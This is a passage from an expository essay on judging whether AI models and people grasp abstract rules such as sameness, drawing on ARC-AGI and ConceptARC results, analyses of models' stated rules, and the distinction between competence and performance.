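| Solver and input | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Intended rule, all grids |
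|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 57.5% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 23.5% |
| People, images | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% | – |

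The figures for people's rules leave out the 19% that nobody could classify. Even so, people who got the grid right seem to have used the intended idea considerably more often than the models did.

With text input, o3 produced about 20 percentage points more correct grids than Claude, yet the two stated the intended rule equally often. About half of o3's advantage came from correct grids for which it gave some other rule. The other half arose because Claude more often stated the intended rule and then produced the wrong grid. With images, o3, Claude and Gemini all stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, partly because they had trouble reading the grid's size from the picture. Accuracy therefore overstated how well o3 and Gemini identified the intended rule from text, and understated how well all three models identified it from images.

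On the sameness tasks, o3 got 83% of the grids right from text but only 27% from images, while people got 68%. In the image versions of these tasks, 48% of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended, compared with an average of 27% across all the concepts.

A stated rule may not be the one the model used. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from its stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined, but a model could still have produced the grid some other way and then described it. The researchers also repeated 48 test grids three times, and each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, so the results describe tendencies rather than a fixed method for each task.

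The comparison with people is also uneven, because people saw coloured pictures and the models in the text condition saw numbers. People given a grid of digits might well try sorting them too. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but reply that earlier claims about humanlike abstraction relied on high scores with the same numerical input.

They also ran a small invariance test, replacing the ten digits that stand for colours with symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 (averages of two runs). A system that had learned only the abstract rules should score about the same with either set of characters, so they infer that the model had overfitted to the digits. But part of the drop may have occurred because a language model reads rows of punctuation less reliably than rows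 of digits.

### One success and ten

A newer benchmark shows that a model's success rate can depend heavily on how many test grids it must solve per task. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new tasks for the same 16 concepts, and used it to make 100 tasks per concept, with ten test grids per task. The best model they tested, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one of the ten grids on 93% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23%.

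If the model had a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, independently of the others, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of tasks (0.635¹⁰). It actually did so on 23%, because success on one grid goes with success on the others from the same task. We would expect this if the model sometimes has a rule that works on every grid and sometimes has one that works only on certain grids. But a model with the right rule can also make mistakes in applying it. If it got one grid in ten wrong this way, it would complete only 35% of tasks, so the 23% can't be read as the share of tasks for which it had the right rule.

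Sameness was among the concepts the models handled worst. Qwen3.5-27B scored 36% on it, compared with 83% on finding centres, and no model scored above 44%. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity grouped tasks more by what the solver has to do, such as recolouring or moving objects, than by concept. In one layer of Qwen3.5-27B, two tasks with the same action were closer together than two with different actions 73% of the time. The equivalent figure for concepts was 64.5%, and chance would give 50%. They did not intervene on this activity, so we don't know whether the model relies on it.

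### What the current scores establish

AI reasoning models now do better than people on ARC-AGI-1. Beger and colleagues report that a pre-release version of o3 scored 88% on a set of 100 tasks, whereas people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. This is strong evidence that a model can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples and apply them exactly. Many of the puzzles involve comparing shapes or colours, so a model probably has to judge sameness correctly in a wide range of cases to do this well.

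The score is much weaker evidence about vision. Beger and colleagues note that almost all ARC evaluations give the model grids as numbers. Two cells have the same colour if they contain the same digit, so the model receives colours already grouped into categories and never has to compare noisy pixels. It still has to work out which cells form an object and whether two objects have the same shape. The score also doesn't show which rules the model used. The analysis of stated rules covered only three models from 2025. Those models tended to sort colour codes, and newer models may have stopped doing this or may still do it while scoring higher.

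ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in the series, makes some unintended rules harder to rely on. Its small games come without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal and the rules by acting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model than o3, scored as high as 99.9% and needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model also kept notes in its own compact notation, recording objects, positions and how the controls worked. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program for one game that compared its predictions with what happened next.

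The predictions and notes are better evidence about rules than a score alone, because a mistaken rule leads to failed predictions during the game and researchers can check whether the notes describe the game correctly. This evidence is still limited to games with fixed, predictable mechanics, and ARC Prize says it doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence. The evidence also doesn't isolate sameness, which is only one of many things the player has to judge.

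### Failures can mislead too

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability a system has, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of babies, who look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. They apparently expect things to fall, but they still drop their toys, as if they knew nothing about gravity, because they have poor control of their hands.

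A network's failure can likewise be very weak evidence that it doesn't represent sameness. In the earlier test, a network that relies on a shortcut fails 90% of the time. If a network that represents sameness fails only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the tested network represents sameness from 50% to 5%. But if the images are so unfamiliar that even a network that represents sameness fails 80% of the time, a failure lowers that probability only to 47%.

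In ARC Prize's standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Anyone who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model couldn't work out a third of the games. But whether the memory limit is a superficial constraint depends on the ability being tested, and ARC Prize thinks a generally intelligent system should succeed in the standard setup as well.

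A defender of a network could use this distinction to blame every failure on the display, the instructions or the training. Firestone's examples suggest a reasonable limit on such excuses. If a constraint is to blame, removing it should restore the ability. Researchers once suspected that chimpanzees failed to learn language because their vocal tracts can't produce English sounds, so they taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim. He learned some words but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees and humans really do differ in their capacity for language.

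Firestone put the same-different task in this second group. Kim and colleagues' CNNs had failed at a task people found trivial, and he argued that neither sharper eyesight nor a different choice of labels could explain the gap. Funke and colleagues' pretrained network and Gupta and colleagues' meta-learned CNNs later succeeded, so he now seems to have been too quick to call the difference deep. His own article describes a closely parallel case, in which many networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, but use shape after training on images where texture no longer predicts the category.

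Unlike removing the other constraints, changing a network's training can give it an ability it did not have. The baby already expects objects to fall before anyone devises a better test, but a CNN that needs different training to solve the task did not have the ability beforehand. Retraining shows only that its architecture could acquire it. Similarly, a small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained from scratch got 17.6% of the test grids right with three examples per task and 77.4% with 24. The first score accurately measured what the network had learned from three examples, but it was a poor measure of what the network could learn from more.

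### The same standard for people and animals

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that researchers not credit a machine with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its behaviour. This is a version of Morgan's Canon, a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for research on animals. The paper describes rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtle colours, despite their poor colour vision, but were smelling the paint.

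The rule is sensible, but researchers seldom apply it to people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of measuring other minds against an inflated view of human ability. In Young and Wasserman's experiments on sameness, for example, about a fifth of the people gave graded answers like the pigeons'. A test with only uniform and completely varied displays would not have revealed this.

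Scoring can also favour people. Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of their 482 participants, most for empty or nonsensical explanations and the rest for failing very easy tasks. This is good practice, since a bored participant tells us little about human ability, but evaluators don't usually discard a model's answers because its explanation makes no sense. The number of attempts also affects scores. People got 88% of the sameness grids right within three tries, but 68% on the first try.

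Human results sometimes describe a group rather than a person, and comparing a group of people with a single model makes the gap look larger than it is. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people can solve every task in ARC-AGI-2, meaning at least two of the two to ten people who tried each task succeeded. In Beger and colleagues' data, at least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 ConceptARC grids, whereas individuals got 73% of the grids right on their first try. At least one of the three models stated the intended rule for 454 grids when the input was text.

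The one legitimate reason to treat people differently from networks is that we start with much more evidence about people. They use "same" correctly in conversation, explain their choices and apply the relation to things they have never seen. Suppose this makes us 90% confident that a person represents sameness before any test. Passing the weak test, which 90% of shortcut users would also pass, raises that to only 90.5%. The score is equally weak evidence for a person and a network, so nearly all of our confidence in the person comes from what we already knew.
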